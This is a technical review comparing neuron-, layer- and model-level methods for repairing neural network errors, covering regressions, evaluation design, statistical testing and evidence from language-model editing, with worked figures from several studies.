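The smallest repairs come from a study of networks for radiotherapy planning. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained networks to decide whether a planning request could go to automated planning or needed a physicist. Four written rules determined the correct decision. The researchers planted a flaw in each of 18 networks, each with 433 parameters, usually by arranging the training data to hide one rule. For example, if every training request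 that broke the jaw rule also broke the maximum-dose rule, the network learned to ignore the jaw.

Nusrat and Nusrat then gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, the rules and each network's weights, but no data and no way to run code. It identified the flaw in 16 networks and repaired all 16. They compared its edits with ordinary fine-tuning on 200,000 labelled requests.

| Repair | Networks repaired | Parameters changed | Correct decisions broken, of about 417,000 requests |
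|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 16 of 18 | 1 to 53, median 3 | None in 14 repairs, 2 and 18 in the others |
| Fine-tuning, original training schedule | 18 of 18 | 432 or 433 | 0 to 114, median 3 |
| Fine-tuning, constant learning rate | 18 of 18 | 378 to 431 | 0 to 2,538, median 32 |

Random edits of the same number and size left an average error of 51% on the affected requests, so the choice of edits mattered. But fine-tuning also did very little harm. With the original schedule, it typically broke 3 decisions in 417,000 while changing nearly every parameter. The main benefit of the smaller edits is that a physicist can read and check them.

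The experiment also tests the choice of weights separately from the procedure used to change them. In four earlier pilot networks, the language model rebuilt the missing rule by editing 22 to 36 parameters. Nusrat and Nusrat then used gradient descent to train only the units the model had edited, but this did not repair the networks. Most of those units had been almost inactive, and a ReLU unit that stays off receives no gradient. When they trained active units instead, the best run corrected 78% of the failures, and the runs changed between 128 and 1,952 of 16,000 other decisions.

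The choice of units also conflicts with the usual assumption of neuron-level repair that a few badly trained neurons cause the error. In the pilot networks, the language model mostly put the missing rule into units that were doing almost nothing. These units were convenient places to add new behaviour, and a method that selects neurons active on failing inputs would probably have missed them.

These networks are an easy case because most of the planted flaws were visible in single units, and simple statistics chosen for each kind of flaw also found them. The language model identified only one of three hidden triggers. When Nusrat and Nusrat forced it to answer after its time ran out, its edit to a healthy network broke 2,018 correct decisions. Some successful edits used such large weights that the network failed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for running networks quickly, and sent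 every request to automated planning. Engineers should therefore test a repair in the number format the network will use.

### When a few weights are enough

The best argument for neuron-level repair is that it needs few failing examples. RepTran worked with as few as 14, and CARE and Arachne need no new training data. The methods also need correctly classified inputs, to protect the network's existing correct behavior. They are also useful when the engineer wants to correct one serious kind of misclassification and can tolerate some damage elsewhere.

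The argument that a person can inspect the repair applies to fewer methods. A person can check an edit to three parameters in a network that follows written rules, but not an edit to 472 weights in a transformer or to a tenth of the neurons in an image classifier.

Errors also seem to involve more weights than the smallest repairs change. In RepTran's experiments, performance improved sharply as the number of weights changed rose from 11 to 236, then levelled off. Those 236 weights are only 0.005% of the weights in the repaired part of the network, so a small repair can work, but an engineer cannot know in advance how many weights it must change.

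Changing only a few weights does not guarantee few side effects. RepTran broke more correct answers than a PRoViT repair that could change a whole layer. The repair procedure may matter as much as the number of weights changed. Gradient descent worked well on the whole feed-forward part of the transformer but badly on selected weights in Pasichnyk's experiment and the clinical networks. I-REPAIR's large accuracy losses fit the same pattern. The evidence comes from a few studies that used different networks and data, so it suggests this pattern but does not prove it.

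Testers can predict some of the correct answers that a repair will break. Ishimoto (2023) built models to do this, which scored 0.931 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models that predicted which errors a repair would fix scored 0.768. An engineer could use such predictions to choose which correct answers to check first, or to include more of them in the search.

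## Setting up a fair comparison between levels

Developers of repair methods usually test them on networks and data of their own choosing. GenMuNN was tested only on MNIST, and DISTRREP, a neuron-level method that repairs the riskiest misclassifications first, only on BDD100K, a set of driving images. In an interview study that You and colleagues cite, engineers gave these differences in testing as one reason for not using repair methods in industry. They also worried that a repair would improve accuracy but reduce fairness or robustness, or cause errors on inputs the network had previously handled correctly. The 16-method study was a response to both concerns.

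### Choosing methods and networks

You et al. searched software engineering and machine learning venues for the words "repair", "debug" and "fix". They found 36 methods and ran 16 of them. The search terms affected which methods counted as layer-level repair. Surgical fine-tuning, which its developers describe as adaptation, is not among the 36.

Before using a method, You and colleagues reran it on its original benchmark to check that their results matched the published ones. Without this check, a poor result might only reflect a mistake in their version. They then ran the method on up to five pairs of dataset and network.

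| Dataset and network | Layers | Classes | Training images | Validation images | Repair images | Test images | Methods with a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 8 | 10 | 54,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 14 |
| UTKFace, FaceNet | 11 | 2 | 17,778 | 1,975 | 1,976 | 1,976 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 42 | 10 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 15 |
| CIFAR10S, ResNet18 | 69 | 10 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 13 |
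| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 249 | 1,000 | 1.2 million | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 9 |

### Keeping the four sets apart

The training images are used to train the original network, the repair images to provide extra data to the methods that need it, the validation images to choose which repaired version to keep, and the test images to measure the result. You et al. note that some earlier papers used part of the test set for repair. This can raise a method's score because the method learns from the same images that are later used to evaluate it.

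Choosing the final network by its accuracy on the test set is a subtler mistake. Suppose ten candidate repairs each change the outcome for a different 100 of 5,000 test images, and each change is equally likely to be a fix or a break. None of the candidates is a real improvement, but the best will typically show a net gain of about 15 images, or 0.3 percentage points, which is larger than many of the accuracy gains in the repair literature.

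The ImageNet split is weaker than the others. You et al. started from a pretrained DenseNet121 and drew the 50,000 validation images from ImageNet's training set, so the network had probably already learned from them. These images can't show whether a repair overfits the training data, so the study may have kept a worse version of some networks than it could have. The test results still accurately measure the versions it kept. You et al. could have avoided the problem by validating on some of the other 50,000 images, which they divided between repair and testing.

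CIFAR10S has two problems of its own. If You and colleagues split its original test set at random, the repair set contained the other version, colour or grey, of about half of the test images. The validation images came from the training data, where colour predicts the class, so choosing a network on them can favour one that relies on colour, the fault a repair ought to remove.

### Repetitions and significance tests

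You et al. ran each method three times on each dataset and compared the methods with t-tests, which compare the size of a difference with the variation between results. Sixteen methods form 120 pairs, so even if no two methods really differed, a threshold of 0.05 would produce about six false differences for each measure.

The study uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit such errors. For m tests, the procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

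k-th smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 × k / m

The correction then accepts the k smallest p-values as significant, which limits the expected share of false findings among them. With 120 tests, a lone small p-value would have to be below about 0.0004 to be accepted.

These tests compare individual methods, so a claim about layer-level repair in general rests on only two methods. Running each of them three times does not show how other layer-level methods would perform. The repetitions also start from the same trained network, so they measure randomness in the repair but not how the result would vary with another network. Pasichnyk's layer repair, for example, gained seven images on one ResNet-18 and lost two on another.

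Repeating a repair doesn't remove the luck of which images are in the test set either. For a single repaired network that fixes F images and breaks B, an approximate check is McNemar's test, which treats the change in accuracy as significant at the 0.05 level if

|F − B| / √(F + B) > 1.96

If a repair changes the outcome for 100 images, it must fix about 20 more than it breaks. On the CIFAR-10 test set of 5,000 images, that is 0.4 percentage points.

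### Missing results

Sixteen methods tested on five datasets give 80 combinations, and 17 of them have no result. You et al. give each of the 17 one of three labels. "Corrupted" means the method ran but lowered accuracy by over 10%. "Failure" means the method broke down, as when NeuRecover found too little difference between earlier versions of the CIFAR10S network to locate a fault. "Unadaptable" means the method did not suit the network or dataset. VeRe was unadaptable on four of the five datasets. NeuRecover was unadaptable on ImageNet because the downloaded network came without its earlier versions.

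| Level | Possible cells | Corrupted | Failure | Unadaptable | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Layer | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Neuron | 40 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 32 |

All five corrupted cells belong to model-level methods, three to Editable Training and one each to Apricot and HybridRepair. Excluding them removes the worst model-level results from the averages, but I-REPAIR's smaller, still severe losses stay in the neuron-level average.

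How the corrupted cells are counted matters for the ranking. You et al. report an average relative gain in accuracy of 0.17% for model-level methods and an average loss of 1.01% for neuron-level ones. If each corrupted cell counts as a 10% loss, the smallest the label allows, the model-level average becomes a loss of about 1.5%. But an engineer with a validation set would probably notice the damage and keep the original network. Counting each corrupted cell as no change gives an average gain of 0.14%, close to the published figure. So the model-level advantage in accuracy depends on someone checking the repaired network before using it.

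An unadaptable cell may reflect a problem in one tool's code rather than a limit of the repair level. Such cells also mean that the averages cover different datasets. For example, layer-level repair has no ImageNet result. CIFAR-10 is the best single dataset for comparing methods, since only Editable Training has no result on it.

### What still changes along with the level

The datasets differ in several ways at once. ImageNet has the most classes and the deepest network, which is also the only one that You and colleagues did not train themselves. They conclude that repair works better on small networks, but the number of classes or the starting accuracy could explain the same pattern. Separating these causes would require testing several networks on each dataset.

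The procedure also changes with the level.

| Level | Gradient descent | Search | Solver or formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Apricot, Editable Training, FSGMix, DeepRepair, HUDD, HybridRepair | None | None |
| Layer | None | None | 3M-DNN, REASSURE |
| Neuron | I-REPAIR, INNER | Arachne, CARE, NeuRecover, DISTRREP, GenMuNN | VeRe |

All the model-level methods in the study use only gradient descent, while none of the layer-level methods use it. A difference in results between these two levels could just as well come from the difference between training and constraint solving. The closest comparison of levels under a similar procedure is the six model-level methods against I-REPAIR and INNER.

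Even those eight methods do not use the same data. Four of the six model-level methods need extra images, and so does I-REPAIR. The repair set is a ninth as large as the training set on CIFAR-10, and more than a fifth as large on CIFAR10S. The CIFAR10S repair images are also better than the training images, because colour does not predict their class. HUDD, which retrains on some of them, had the largest accuracy gain on CIFAR10S. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images might have done as well, but the study did not test this.

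Tuning and computing time also differed between methods. You et al. kept each method's default settings where they could, but sometimes searched a grid of settings when they moved retraining methods to new datasets. On CIFAR-10, run times ranged from 49 seconds for 3M-DNN to 227 hours for Apricot. You et al. do not report how far each method moved the weights, so their results cannot separate the effect of changing few weights from that of changing them only slightly.

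The study is still a useful guide to the 16 tools, because its conditions are close to those of an engineer choosing between HUDD and Arachne, who would run each with its own procedure and data. It is much less useful for explaining why one tool did better.

### AIREPAIR

AIREPAIR, a platform by Song and colleagues, handles part of the practical problem of comparing repair tools. It converts one trained network to the format each tool needs, runs the tools in separate software environments, and measures the network before and after repair. The 2026 SHARPEN paper by Sun and colleagues still cites it as a platform for evaluating repair methods.

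Song and colleagues tested five tools on 11 networks and four datasets, with three repetitions. Only Apricot, DeepRepair and DL2 ran on the eight image classifiers. DeepState and RNNRepair ran on recurrent networks, which process an input as a sequence.

Song and colleagues used ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so a reader can compare depths on the same data. In this respect their design is better than that of the 16-method study. Starting accuracy is still about twice as high on CIFAR-10 as on CIFAR-100.

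But the experiment cannot compare levels, because all five tools can change every weight and are therefore model-level under the definition used here. Song and colleagues instead group tools by procedure, as *QNNRepair* does. They classify Apricot as changing weights directly and DL2, which trains a network to satisfy logical constraints, as adding to the architecture.

The paper describes no separate repair set, and its measures do not count correct answers that a repair turns wrong. Its practical advice also goes beyond its evidence. Song and colleagues recommend trying direct weight changes first, partly because these need neither training data nor a graphics card, but the only such tool they tested, Apricot, needs the training data.

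### Random and plain-training controls

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a study of language models, points out that a successful edit at a chosen place does not show that the place was necessary or the best one. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) gives an example in which optimising edits to 16 random attention heads, small components of a language model, often worked just as well as optimising edits to 16 heads that earlier analysis had linked to truthfulness.

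Simple baselines have outperformed more elaborate tools in neighbouring fields. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing DNN Architecture*, studied mistakes in a network's design and training settings, such as too high a learning rate. They counted a fault as fixed only if performance improved significantly across several runs. Random search over the settings clearly beat AutoTrainer, a dedicated repair tool, and was competitive with two advanced optimisers. A larger time budget helped random search but not AutoTrainer, so a comparison at one budget could have been misleading.

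*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) shows that a test of fault localisation needs to accept more than one correct answer. The best average recall (the share of known faults found) among existing localisation tools was 0.31. Recall rose to as much as 0.61 when alternative repairs that worked equally well also counted.

The most complete set of controls comes from work on repairing ordinary program code. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) compared three ways for language models to respond to 488 failed programs: rewriting the part that localisation blamed, rewriting a random part of the same length, and writing a whole new program without using information from the failure. The localised rewrite beat the random one by 11 to 1 across the pooled models, but the difference was not significant for any single model. A network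 repair study could use the same three arms, with ordinary retraining in place of the new program.

Among studies of network repair, *RepTran* comes closest to this design, because it repeats its comparison with random weights at four sizes, from 11 to 944 weights. With equal numbers of weights, its repair rate was significantly higher than that of the modified Arachne in only one of eight comparisons, which used 11 weights.

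### A design that isolates the level

A controlled experiment would change which weights may move and hold everything else fixed.

1. Train five networks from different random starts for each combination of two architectures and two datasets. This gives 20 networks and separates the effect of the architecture from that of the data.
2. Give every repair the same failing images, the same correctly classified images and the same amount of computation.
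3. Use one optimiser, and try the same number of learning rates for each level. Lee and colleagues tried three learning rates in their layer experiments and stopped training according to held-out data. When they switched to another optimiser, AdamW, the pattern was similar but the gaps were smaller.
4. Compare six arms: all weights, diagnosed layers, random layers, diagnosed neurons, random neurons, and all weights trained on ordinary data without the failing images. The random layers should contain about as many weights as the diagnosed ones, and the random neurons should come from the same layers as the diagnosed ones.
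5. Decide in advance how to treat a ruined network. One reasonable rule is to keep the original whenever validation accuracy falls by more than a set amount, and to count that as no repair.
6. Open the test set once, after all choices are final.

Holding the size of the change equal takes an extra step. If δ is the difference between the repaired and the original weights, the experimenter can set a limit r and, after each training step, replace δ with

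δ × min(1, r / ‖δ‖)

This shrinks any change larger than r. Weight changes of the same size can still have unequal effects, and 3M-DNN showed that a small change can ruin a network. A second comparison should therefore match the repairs on the share of validation images whose predicted class changes. The experimenter should also run each level without a limit. If neuron-level repair does less damage only because it makes smaller changes, its advantage will appear in the unlimited runs and disappear in the matched ones.

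Each arm should then run at several values of r, because comparing two methods at a single setting can rank them wrongly. The CIFAR-10 network in the 16-method study got 689 of 5,000 test images wrong. Suppose method P fixes 10% of these errors and breaks 0.5% of all test images, for a net gain of 44 images, while method Q fixes 20% and breaks 2%, for a net gain of 38. P looks slightly better at these settings, but if a gentler setting of Q fixes 14% and breaks 0.5%, its net gain is 71, so Q is better when both methods break 0.5%. Plotting the repair rate against the negative flip rate for every setting would show this.

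The statistical test should pair the arms on each network, since some networks are easier to repair than others, and it should have enough pairs. *RepTran* compares methods over nine repair tasks per dataset with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the sizes and signs of the differences. With nine pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.004, even if one method wins every time. *RepTran* also uses the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With 13 or more tests, even a method that won every time would not reach significance at the 0.05 level, a problem that using twenty networks would avoid.

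Repeating the comparison with a second optimiser would show whether the ranking of levels depends on the procedure, as it did when Sinitsin and colleagues edited a ResNet-18. Using only gradient descent could put neuron-level repair at a disadvantage, because gradient descent cannot use inactive units like those the language model edited in the clinical networks.

The computing time would be manageable on small images. Twenty networks, six arms and five sizes of change make 600 repairs. FSGMix took 13 minutes on CIFAR-10, and at that rate the 600 repairs would take about 131 hours. Trying three learning rates would raise this to about 390 hours, which is less than two runs of Apricot.

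## What the comparison found, from MNIST to ImageNet

In the comparison by You and colleagues, model-level repair had the best average accuracy and corrected the largest share of errors, but it produced all five ruined networks. The table gives changes in accuracy relative to the starting accuracy.

| Level | Results reported | Average change in accuracy | Average repair rate | Running time on CIFAR-10 |
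|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 25 | +0.17% | 14.82% | 13 minutes to 227 hours |
| Layer | 6 | −0.50% | 5.99% | 49 seconds to 4 minutes |
| Neuron | 32 | −1.01% | 7.32% | 4 minutes to 39 hours |

The study's two model-level averages do not match its 25 individual results, which average a gain of 0.32% and a repair rate of 19.5%. The ranking is the same with either pair of figures.

The best evidence for model-level repair is how often it corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy. You et al. report that only 11 of the 63 cells met this standard and that ten of those were model-level, although their detailed results contain 12 cells that met it. If the missing results count as failures, model-level methods still did better on the published count, succeeding in 10 of 30 attempts, compared with 1 of 50 for the other two levels together.

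At least five of the model-level successes come from MNIST, where Apricot, FSGMix, DeepRepair, HUDD and HybridRepair all raised accuracy and fixed between 18% and 74% of the original network's errors. That network made only 105 errors, so these percentages represent few images. FSGMix classified about seven more images correctly than the original network and DeepRepair five or six more, which could easily be luck.

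The levels also overlap in repair rate. Significance tests put Apricot, Editable Training and HUDD in the top group. HybridRepair shares the second group with two neuron-level methods, I-REPAIR and INNER. FSGMix and DeepRepair are in the third, with Arachne, CARE, NeuRecover and the layer-level 3M-DNN. These tests therefore give little support for choosing FSGMix over Arachne on the grounds that model-level repair fixes more errors.

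### How much the ranking depends on missing results

The averages exclude the five networks that lost more than 10% of their accuracy. The table shows how the accuracy ranking changes under other assumptions. It gives two model-level figures, one starting from the published average of +0.17% and the other from the +0.32% in the detailed results.

| Calculation | Model, from published average | Model, from detailed results | Layer | Neuron |
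|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing results left out | +0.17% | +0.32% | −0.50% | −1.01% |
| Each ruined network counted as a 10% loss | −1.5% | −1.4% | −0.50% | −1.01% |
| Every missing result counted as no change | +0.14% | +0.27% | −0.30% | −0.81% |
| HUDD on CIFAR10S left out | −0.03% | +0.13% | −0.50% | −1.01% |

Model-level repair ranks first if the ruined networks count as rejected repairs, but last if they count as losses. A loss of about 8% per ruined network would be enough to put it behind neuron-level repair.

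However, engineers who checked each repaired network would also reject smaller failures at the other levels. On CIFAR-10, I-REPAIR fixed 19.59% of the errors but had a negative flip rate of 7.36%, so accuracy fell from 86.22% to about 81.6%. That one result accounts for about a sixth of the total accuracy loss behind the neuron-level average. If engineers rejected every repair that lowered accuracy, only the gains would be left to compare. Model-level repair would probably still lead, since it has 13 of the 15 top-three places for accuracy across the five datasets.

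Neuron-level methods take 13 of the 15 bottom-three places, but this ranking also leaves out the ruined networks, which all did worse than every reported one. If they were counted, model-level repair would take at least five of the 15 places. On ImageNet, Apricot, Editable Training and HybridRepair would fill all three.

The average model-level gain also depends heavily on HUDD, which raised accuracy on CIFAR10S by about 5%. Without that result, the average is close to zero, though still higher than at the other two levels.

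The layer-level average is the least reliable of the three because it comes from only six results. A single 3% loss among them would be enough to account for the −0.50%.

### Following methods across datasets

You et al. conclude, mainly from Apricot's results, that repair works better on small networks. Arachne's repair rate also falls from MNIST to ImageNet, but FSGMix does not fit the pattern. The table gives repair rates, with the relative change in accuracy in brackets. An asterisk marks a repair rate calculated from the reported accuracy and negative flip rate.

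| Method | MNIST, 8 layers | CIFAR-10, 42 layers | CIFAR10S, 69 layers | ImageNet, 249 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | 74.0% (+1.18%) | 37%* (−0.34%) | 2.6% (−0.66%) | Ruined |
| FSGMix | 17.8% (+0.15%) | 0.3%* (+0.03%) | 1.7% (+0.16%) | 13%* (+0.23%) |
| Arachne | 12.7% (−0.15%) | 5.4% (−0.01%) | 4.3% (−0.23%) | 0.3% (−0.03%) |

Apricot's sharp drop between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR10S may be due more to the data than to the size of the network. Apricot uses only the training images, and on CIFAR10S the network learns from these to rely on colour. The extra copies that guide the repair are trained on the same images, so they probably make the same mistakes. HUDD succeeded on the same network with repair images that lack this bias, which fits the explanation, though the study did not test it.

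Arachne corrected more images on ImageNet than on MNIST, but its repair rate was lower because the ImageNet network made about 67 times as many errors. Its repair rates correspond to about 13 corrected images on MNIST, 37 on CIFAR-10, 148 on CIFAR10S and 24 on ImageNet. A method that changes a few weights to correct particular mistakes may fix a similar number of images on any network. If so, its repair rate will fall as the number of errors grows.

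FSGMix's repair rate was over 40 times higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. But while it fixed about 920 ImageNet predictions, it broke about 880 others. The net gain of 41 images in 25,000 is not statistically significant by McNemar's test on a single repaired network. Further training of a large network corrects many predictions and breaks many others, so a repair rate of 13% need not mean that the method found and removed the cause of the errors.

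Editable Training on CIFAR10S shows the same problem on a larger scale. The study reports that the method fixed 36.49% of the errors, or more than 1,200 images, but accuracy ended at 65.48%, slightly below where it started. Ranked by repair rate, this is one of the study's best results.

Only three of the six model-level methods, FSGMix, DeepRepair and HUDD, ran on all five datasets without ruining a network. HUDD placed in the top three for accuracy on four of the datasets. DeepRepair kept accuracy on MNIST, UTKFace and CIFAR10S within about 0.1% of the starting value. You and colleagues attribute the three methods' reliability to the small changes they make to the training data.

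Five of the eight neuron-level methods also ran on every dataset, but they did not always improve the model. GenMuNN fixed no errors on four of the five datasets. CARE ran for 65 hours on ImageNet and left accuracy unchanged at 71.70%.

### Robustness to adversarial attacks

You et al. conclude that model-level methods are the most likely to preserve robustness. Two of them, Apricot and Editable Training, produced by far the largest improvements. On MNIST, Apricot reduced the adversarial success rate by 69.87%, to 23.17%, and Editable Training reduced it by 79.76%, to 15.93%. (The study's text gives Apricot's improvement as 73.97%, which is its repair rate.) Apricot also reduced the rate by 67.85% on CIFAR-10.

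These improvements did not carry over to every dataset. Apricot made the UTKFace network 6.80% easier to attack and the CIFAR10S network 1.09% easier. HUDD, the best method for accuracy, reduced robustness on all five datasets. The study calls Editable Training the most stable method for robustness because it never reduced robustness, but it has results on only two datasets because it ruined the other three networks.

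Smaller differences in robustness are unreliable because the methods do not share a starting point. Dividing out each reported change gives the adversarial success rate before repair. This rate should be the same for every method, since they all repaired the same CIFAR-10 network, but it differs.

| Method | Level | Rate after repair | Reported improvement | Implied rate before repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
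| Apricot | Model | 20.90% | 67.85% | 65.0% |
| I-REPAIR | Neuron | 51.17% | 21.76% | 65.4% |
| INNER | Neuron | 58.03% | 11.40% | 65.5% |
| DISTRREP | Neuron | 59.73% | 4.73% | 62.7% |
| FSGMix | Model | 65.37% | −0.26% | 65.2% |
| GenMuNN | Neuron | 67.47% | −0.40% | 67.2% |
| VeRe | Neuron | 72.90% | −0.83% | 72.3% |

The implied starting rates range from 62.7% to 72.3%. On CIFAR10S the range is wider, from about 73% for GenMuNN to 88% for Editable Training. One possible reason is that You and colleagues converted some networks between two software libraries before measuring them. They checked that this did not change performance, but an attack can be sensitive to differences that do not show up in ordinary accuracy.

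GenMuNN neither fixed nor broke a single prediction on CIFAR10S, yet its adversarial success rate rose by 2.75%, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Apricot's gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are far too large to be this kind of noise. They are also surprising, since Apricot does not train on adversarial examples. Testing with a second type of attack would be a useful check.

I-REPAIR's improvement on CIFAR-10 is harder to judge. The study counts only attacks on correctly classified images, and I-REPAIR lowered accuracy by almost five percentage points. This could explain part, but not all, of its 14-point reduction in the adversarial success rate.

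### Running time

The two layer-level methods were the fastest. 3M-DNN took under a minute on each of the four datasets where it worked, and REASSURE took 13 seconds on MNIST and just over four minutes on CIFAR-10. Both save time by working on a small part of the network.

At the other two levels, the method mattered more than the level. The nine methods with results on ImageNet took the following times:

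| Method | Level | Time on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| INNER | Neuron | 2 h 9 min |
| GenMuNN | Neuron | 2 h 25 min |
| DISTRREP | Neuron | 3 h 20 min |
| Arachne | Neuron | 7 h 41 min |
| HUDD | Model | 12 h 6 min |
| FSGMix | Model | 25 h 32 min |
| DeepRepair | Model | 35 h 22 min |
| CARE | Neuron | 65 h 6 min |
| I-REPAIR | Neuron | 144 h 30 min |

The four fastest methods and the two slowest are all neuron-level. Changing fewer weights does not always save time, because the method must first find which weights to change and may then test thousands of candidate values. GenMuNN searched for 52 hours on CIFAR10S without correcting anything.

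Longer computing time did not reliably produce a better repair either. Editable Training took 78 hours on MNIST and 323 hours on CIFAR10S, where accuracy fell slightly. On MNIST, Apricot corrected about 78 images in just under 14 hours, while HUDD raised accuracy by 0.73 percentage points in 65 seconds, so it must have corrected at least 36 images. These times exclude labelling the extra images that HUDD needs.

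### Level or size of change

You and colleagues found that drastic model-level repairs both fix more errors and introduce more new ones, and the same pattern holds at the neuron level. Some of the difference between levels may therefore come from the size of the change. The table shows how many CIFAR-10 test images each method corrected and how many it caused to be misclassified, calculated from the reported accuracies, repair rates and negative flip rates.

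| Method | Level | Fixed, share of all images | Broken, share of all images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | Model | 5.08% | 5.37% | 10.5% |
| I-REPAIR | Neuron | 2.70% | 7.36% | 10.1% |
| INNER | Neuron | 1.22% | 1.35% | 2.6% |
| NeuRecover | Neuron | 0.95% | 1.37% | 2.3% |
| Arachne | Neuron | 0.75% | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| VeRe | Neuron | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| FSGMix | Model | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

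FSGMix can change every weight but altered the outcome for only two or three of the 5,000 images, while I-REPAIR, which changes only selected weights, altered the outcome for about 500. The number of weights a method can change is therefore a poor predictor of how much the network's behaviour will change.

Apricot and I-REPAIR come closest to a fair comparison because they changed about the same number of outcomes. Apricot fixed nearly twice as many images and broke fewer, which favours model-level repair. But Apricot had all 45,000 training images and took 227 hours, while I-REPAIR is designed to work without the training set and took 36 minutes. Even with the extra data and time, Apricot produced a model slightly less accurate than the original.

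Most of these methods break about as many images as they fix, as one would expect if a repair mostly changed which difficult images the network gets right, and not how many. A method that found the real cause of the errors should fix many more images than it breaks, and none of the larger changes in the table did.

### Evidence from language models

Research on language models offers more direct comparisons between changing all the weights and changing a few. The task is usually to add new knowledge without losing old abilities, which resembles repair without regressions.

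In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 facts to models with about 1.3 billion parameters. They compared three methods: full fine-tuning, which updates every weight; LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing layers; and sparse memory fine-tuning, which updates a few rows of a large memory table inside the model. The models learned a similar amount with each method, but their scores on a separate set of questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning.

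The method picks rows that the model uses heavily for the new facts and rarely for ordinary text. When Lin and colleagues updated the same number of rows but ignored their use in ordinary text, the model learned about as much but forgot more. So the benefit came partly from choosing weights that the model rarely uses for other inputs, and partly from changing few weights. Such weights may be hard to find in an ordinary image classifier, where every image passes through the same filters.

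A smaller experiment shows why the amount learned has to be equal. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions and measured how much general knowledge it lost.

| Method | Gain on medical questions | Loss on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Memory updates | 2.5 points | 0.4 points |
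| Memory updates with adjustable strength | 3.4 points | 3.3 points |
| LoRA | 4.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Full fine-tuning | 5.4 points | 9.3 points |

Methods that learned more also forgot more, and the same was true between the two versions of the memory method. Full fine-tuning might have forgotten much less if Gupta and colleagues had stopped it at a gain of 2.5 points.

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that methods that edit facts through small, local changes to ordinary weights consistently damaged the models' core abilities. A simple system that looked up the new facts without changing the weights did better in every test.

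The training procedure may cause much of this damage. Many editing studies fine-tune on one fact until the model has learned it and then move on to the next, so later facts overwrite earlier ones. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) instead went through all the facts repeatedly, as in normal training. With one method on an eight-billion-parameter model, this change alone raised the share of successful edits from 3.8% to 90.5%. Training could change the same weights in both cases, so the level of repair cannot explain the difference.

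Yang and colleagues then compared 160 places to edit in that model. The model could learn the new facts through edits at almost any of them, but changing a single matrix preserved general abilities better than changing a whole layer. They also tried training all the weights but dropped that option because it disrupted those abilities. In a final test, they made 100,000 edits to a 72-billion-parameter model by training one matrix, and the model's average score on general tasks fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%.

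Changes in a model's outputs may predict forgetting better than changes in its weights. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) examined what predicts forgetting when a model learns a new task. The best predictor was how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from those of the original model. This measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in language models. Neither the size of the weight changes nor the number of weights changed was a consistent predictor. The paper compared training methods rather than repair levels, but its result fits the CIFAR-10 figures, where FSGMix could change every weight and disturbed almost nothing.

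## Avoiding and repairing regressions

An engineer can reduce the risk of regressions by choosing a repair method that is likely to preserve the network's correct answers. If a newer version of a network has already introduced mistakes, the engineer can train that version differently or keep using the old one alongside it.

### Which repairs broke the fewest correct answers

You et al. report average negative flip rates of 0.94% for layer-level methods, 1.72% for neuron-level methods and 1.94% for model-level methods. The gap between the last two is 0.22 percentage points, less than a tenth the size of the gaps within each level. The table groups the study's individual results by level and type of change.

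| Kind of repair | Results | Average negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level, retraining (Apricot, Editable Training, HUDD) | 11 | 3.2% |
| Model-level, fine-tuning (FSGMix, DeepRepair, HybridRepair) | 13 | 0.7% |
| Neuron-level, gradient descent (I-REPAIR, INNER) | 10 | 4.0% |
| Neuron-level, search or verification (the other six) | 22 | 0.7% |
| Layer-level (3M-DNN, REASSURE) | 6 | 0.9% |

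The fine-tuning row leaves out HybridRepair's apparently misprinted rate on CIFAR10S.

Individual methods differ just as much. At the model level, DeepRepair's regression rate averaged 0.48% and Apricot's averaged 2.25%. At the neuron level, VeRe had a rate of 0.06% and I-REPAIR averaged 4.05%. The explanation from You and colleagues, that larger changes cause more regressions, fits these results better than an explanation based on the level of repair.

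A low rate can also mean that a method did very little. VeRe's figure comes from CIFAR-10 alone, where it fixed only 0.53% of the errors. 3M-DNN neither broke nor fixed anything on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On UTKFace it broke 3.24% of the test images, and this result makes up more than half of the sum used to calculate the layer-level average.

The model-level average leaves out the five ruined networks. A network can lose accuracy only by breaking correct answers, so its negative flip rate must be at least as large as its drop in accuracy. A relative loss of 10%, the smallest that counts as ruined, is 9.03 points on UTKFace, 8.62 on CIFAR-10 and 7.17 on ImageNet. One ruined network comes from each of the first two datasets and three come from ImageNet:

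(25 × 1.94 + 9.03 + 8.62 + 3 × 7.17) / 30 = 2.92

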